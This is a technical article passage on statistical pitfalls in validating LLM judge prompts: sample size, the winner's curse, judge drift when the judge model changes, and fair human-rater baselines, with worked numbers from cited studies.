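Skipping the correction is risky even when the model agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations, tests on raw model scores produced the most false positives when agreement on numeric scores was "almost perfect". This is probably because a judge with little random error can make a small bias look statistically significant.

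*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) also has a model rate everything and people rate a subset, and calculates how many human and model ratings a study needs to reach the desired statistical power. The design assigns more human ratings to the kinds of text where the model's ratings are poor predictors of human ratings.

### More labels don't make up for too few prompts

Human labels measure how well each prompt agrees with people, but the precision of the rank correlation also depends on the number of prompts. If the correlation over 25 prompts is 0.5, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.75, so the criterion could be nearly useless or very good. With 100 prompts, the interval narrows to about 0.33 to 0.64.

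Testing more prompts doesn't require more labels, because the same human verdicts can be used for all of them. Running 100 prompts on 625 pairs takes 62,500 calls to the judge, about as many as ZEPO uses to tune one SummEval prompt. Repeating the test with other judges and qualities would show whether the criterion works more generally.

Too few labels make a good criterion look worse. Suppose the candidates' true agreement with human labels has a standard deviation of 2 points, and any two candidates give different verdicts on 20% of pairs. A true correlation of 0.6 between the criterion and agreement would then appear as about 0.51 with 625 labelled pairs, and as about 0.32 with 100. Noise in the criterion, such as the sampling error of a balance score, lowers the observed correlation further.

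### The best prompt may just be lucky

The highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, which statisticians call the *winner's curse*. If 25 prompts were equally good and any two differed on 20% of pairs, the top scorer would still appear to beat the average by about 6 points on 100 labelled pairs and by 2.5 points on 625.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this happens whenever researchers compare several prompts on the same labelled data, even though no model is trained. It recommends choosing a prompt on one labelled set and reporting its performance on another.

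*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the effect in searches that used correct answers. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classification and arithmetic, and kept a new version if it scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

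The problem also affected an established prompt optimiser, GEPA. When it started from an already good program and used 16 questions to choose between versions, the reported improvements on two tasks were 25 points, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Testing a label-free criterion raises a milder form of this problem. The labels play no part in selecting the criterion's prompt, so they give a fair estimate of its agreement with people. But if researchers use the same labels to find the best candidate and to score it, they overstate that candidate's agreement, and therefore how far the criterion's choice falls short of it. They can avoid this by using half the labels to find the best candidate and the other half to compare it with the criterion's choice.

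A small fresh sample removes the average bias but leaves a lot of noise. Hu and Tang found that scoring the original and final instructions on 64 new items left a typical error of 5.7 points. For two prompts that differ on 20% of items, the expected error is about $\sqrt{0.2/64} = 0.056$, or 5.6 points.

### How many labels is a criterion worth?

Somebody with labels can also just pick the prompt that agrees with them most often. If $q$ is the share of pairs on which two candidates typically differ, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their true agreement with people, then a criterion with a correlation of $r$ is about as useful for choosing a prompt as

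$$n = \frac{q}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{r^2}{1-r^2}$$

labelled pairs. This treats both kinds of error as normally distributed.

| Correlation of the criterion with human agreement | Equivalent labels if $\sigma$ = 2 points | Equivalent labels if $\sigma$ = 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 83 | 13 |
| 0.7 | 240 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 1,070 | 171 |

Both columns assume that $q$ is 20%. When the prompts differ more in quality, a few labels are enough to tell them apart, so the criterion saves less work. Even a fairly good criterion, with a correlation of 0.7, would save fewer labels on one judge than the 625 in the example above.

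### Choosing which texts to label

The calculation assumes that people label random texts and the developer chooses from a fixed list of prompts. Zhen and colleagues try to get more from each label through *active sampling*, which picks the texts that seem most informative. A model then uses people's ratings to write a better prompt.

Their method starts with no labels and repeats four steps:

1. Estimate how uncertain the judge is about each unlabelled text $x$. The uncertainty $U(x)$ is the variance of its scores over four temperatures plus the variance over five paraphrases of the text.
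2. Choose a batch of texts that are uncertain and varied, by maximising $\lambda\sum_x w_x U(x) + (1-\lambda)H$. Here $w_x$ is a weight between 0 and 1 for each text, $H$ is higher when the batch covers different topics evenly, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims.
3. Ask people to rate the batch.
4. Have a model compare the judge's scores with people's and rewrite the prompt.

They tested it on SummEval and a Samsung health-coaching assistant. Most of the improvement in squared error came in the first five rounds, by which point people had labelled 16% of the training texts. Random sampling and another standard method needed 32% to 50% to do as well. If the training set was 60% of SummEval's 1,600 summaries, 16% is about 150 ratings for each quality.

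Some of that improvement may have come from fixing a poor seed prompt. The printed example for SummEval uses a scale from 0 to 5, while people scored from 1 to 5. Correcting the scale would reduce squared error without making the judge better at ranking summaries. The printed algorithm generates the uncertainty scores at random, which contradicts the description in the text. If the program did the same, the advantage came entirely from choosing varied texts.

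Error rose again in later rounds of some experiments, which Zhen and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A developer therefore needs other labels to decide when to stop. Those labels should come from a random sample, because agreement on texts chosen for difficulty would probably be lower than agreement overall.

### Tuning thousands of settings

*Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) used far more labels. It searched 4,480 configurations, which combined judge models, 80 prompts and other settings. To save money, it tested them in stages on 400, 1,200 and 3,548 human-labelled comparisons, dropping the weaker ones along the way. The search cost about $2,000, and the judges it selected outperformed existing ones on held-out data.

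Testing every configuration on 3,548 comparisons would have taken about 16 million judgments, while the first stage took 1.8 million. A search among 25 paraphrases could also work in stages, using a few dozen labels to eliminate the worst prompts and the rest to compare the best remaining ones.

The search also provides some evidence about one label-free criterion, how often a judge reverses its verdicts. Judges that did so more often tended to agree less with people (correlation −0.789). But as with SAGE, the comparison covered many judge models, not just different prompts for one model.

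### Why a test can expire

A test can become out of date through judge drift, in which a fixed judge agrees less with people as conditions change. Kleinkop and colleagues simulated this drift with 500-turn streams of shopping conversations that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. They abruptly changed the mix of human scores after item 214. Several optimisers updated the judge prompt at scheduled points, using the human ratings so far.

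The table shows results for GPT-5.4-nano on one type of stream. Each figure is the median reduction in error compared with never changing the prompt.

| Optimiser | Before the change | Just after | After the next update | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the scoring guide | 58.0% | −12.1% | 10.8% | 24.9% |
| GEPA, then choosing examples | 50.6% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| Choosing examples only | 10.5% | 5.1% | 9.3% | 10.9% |

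The optimiser that had helped most before the change did worse than the original prompt immediately afterwards. On another type of stream, its error was still more than double the original prompt's after the next update. This may be because the update at item 265 compared candidate prompts using ratings from before the change. A validation set therefore has to be recent as well as separate.

No optimiser was best for both judges. Of 23 configurations, only two offered a good trade-off between error and cost with both GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4. The best update schedule also varied. Updating whenever the average error over the last 20 ratings reached 0.4 lowered overall error from 0.53 to 0.47 for one optimiser and from 0.59 to 0.49 for another. A slower trigger, which required an average error of 0.6 over the last 50 ratings, did worse than the fixed schedule for one of these optimisers.

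All of this assumes immediate human ratings for every item, which few companies would have. Twenty labels are also weak evidence of whether a pairwise judge has gone wrong. If the judge's true rate of agreement with people is 75%, the rate measured on 20 pairs has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

Replacing the judge model is another reason to repeat the test. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the main prompt fixed and compared successive versions of two model families on four datasets. After correction for 18 tests, only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B brought a significant improvement, and only on two datasets. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7% with that step. Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points.

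Those small differences don't show that the MiniMax releases are interchangeable. With 419 examples, LLMBar can detect only differences of about 6 points or more if two judges differ on 20% of the examples, and correcting for 18 tests raises that threshold. The best judge also varied by dataset. Since position bias differs between models, a prompt that corrects it in one judge could easily introduce it in a replacement.

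### Whose ratings count?

When raters disagree, someone has to decide whose judgment the model should match. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) notes that a text can have several correct ratings, depending on how a rater interprets the instructions. Combining these ratings into one label hides this, so researchers should keep the individual ratings.

Researchers often compare a judge's agreement with the combined label of several human raters to the agreement between individual raters. This favours the judge, because the combined label has less random error than one person's rating and is therefore easier to match.

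He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, use a fairer baseline. They hold out each rater in turn and measure agreement with the median of the others. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for three software tasks.

| Task and judge | Among raters | Held-out rater and the rest | Judge and combined label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability of code (Mistral Large) | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
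| Adequacy of Java code summaries (GPT-4-turbo) | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Explaining the reason for a code change (GPT-4) | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| The same, where raters disagreed most | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Mistral Large seems better than a person by the usual comparison and worse by the fairer one, though the second difference isn't statistically significant. GPT-4's lead on the most disputed explanations shrinks from 0.24 to 0.06, and the smaller lead isn't significant either.

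Looking only at disputed texts also makes a judge look misleadingly good compared with the human raters. Researchers select these texts because the raters disagreed, so the raters are bound to look bad on them. When He and colleagues put a held-out person in the judge's place on disputed code summaries, that person appeared to beat the other raters too, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead under the same conditions was smaller, at 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python.

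Another fair option is to compare the judge with each rater separately. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), kappa ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 between the judge and each of five experts, and from 0.62 to 0.91 between the experts. These ranges cover three kinds of rating on 135 examples, so they give the judge only general support.

The human baseline also needs enough data. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) checked its judge on 152 items, but only 30 of them had ratings from two people. The kappa between human raters was 0.395, slightly below the judge's 0.405 to 0.469, and the paper concludes that ambiguous labels cause most of the disagreement. With 30 items, the 95% interval for a kappa of 0.395 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7, which is too wide to support that conclusion.

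High agreement can also hide failure on the few items that matter. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) asked models to find faulty items in a grammar benchmark. The models' agreement with the majority of human judges was 0.937 to 0.953, higher than that of a panel of five people. But most items were fine, so a model could agree with people nearly all the time without finding the faulty ones. Six of the seven automated validators were worse than a single human judge at finding them.

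When comparing prompts, it is usually better to spend money on one rating for each of many pairs than on several ratings for each of fewer pairs. If each rater makes random mistakes on 10% of pairs, a true difference of 5 points between prompts shrinks to 4, and the number of pairs needed rises from 625 to about 980. Taking the majority of three raters lowers that number to about 700, but requires 2,100 ratings. A smaller random subset with several ratings per pair can provide the human baseline.
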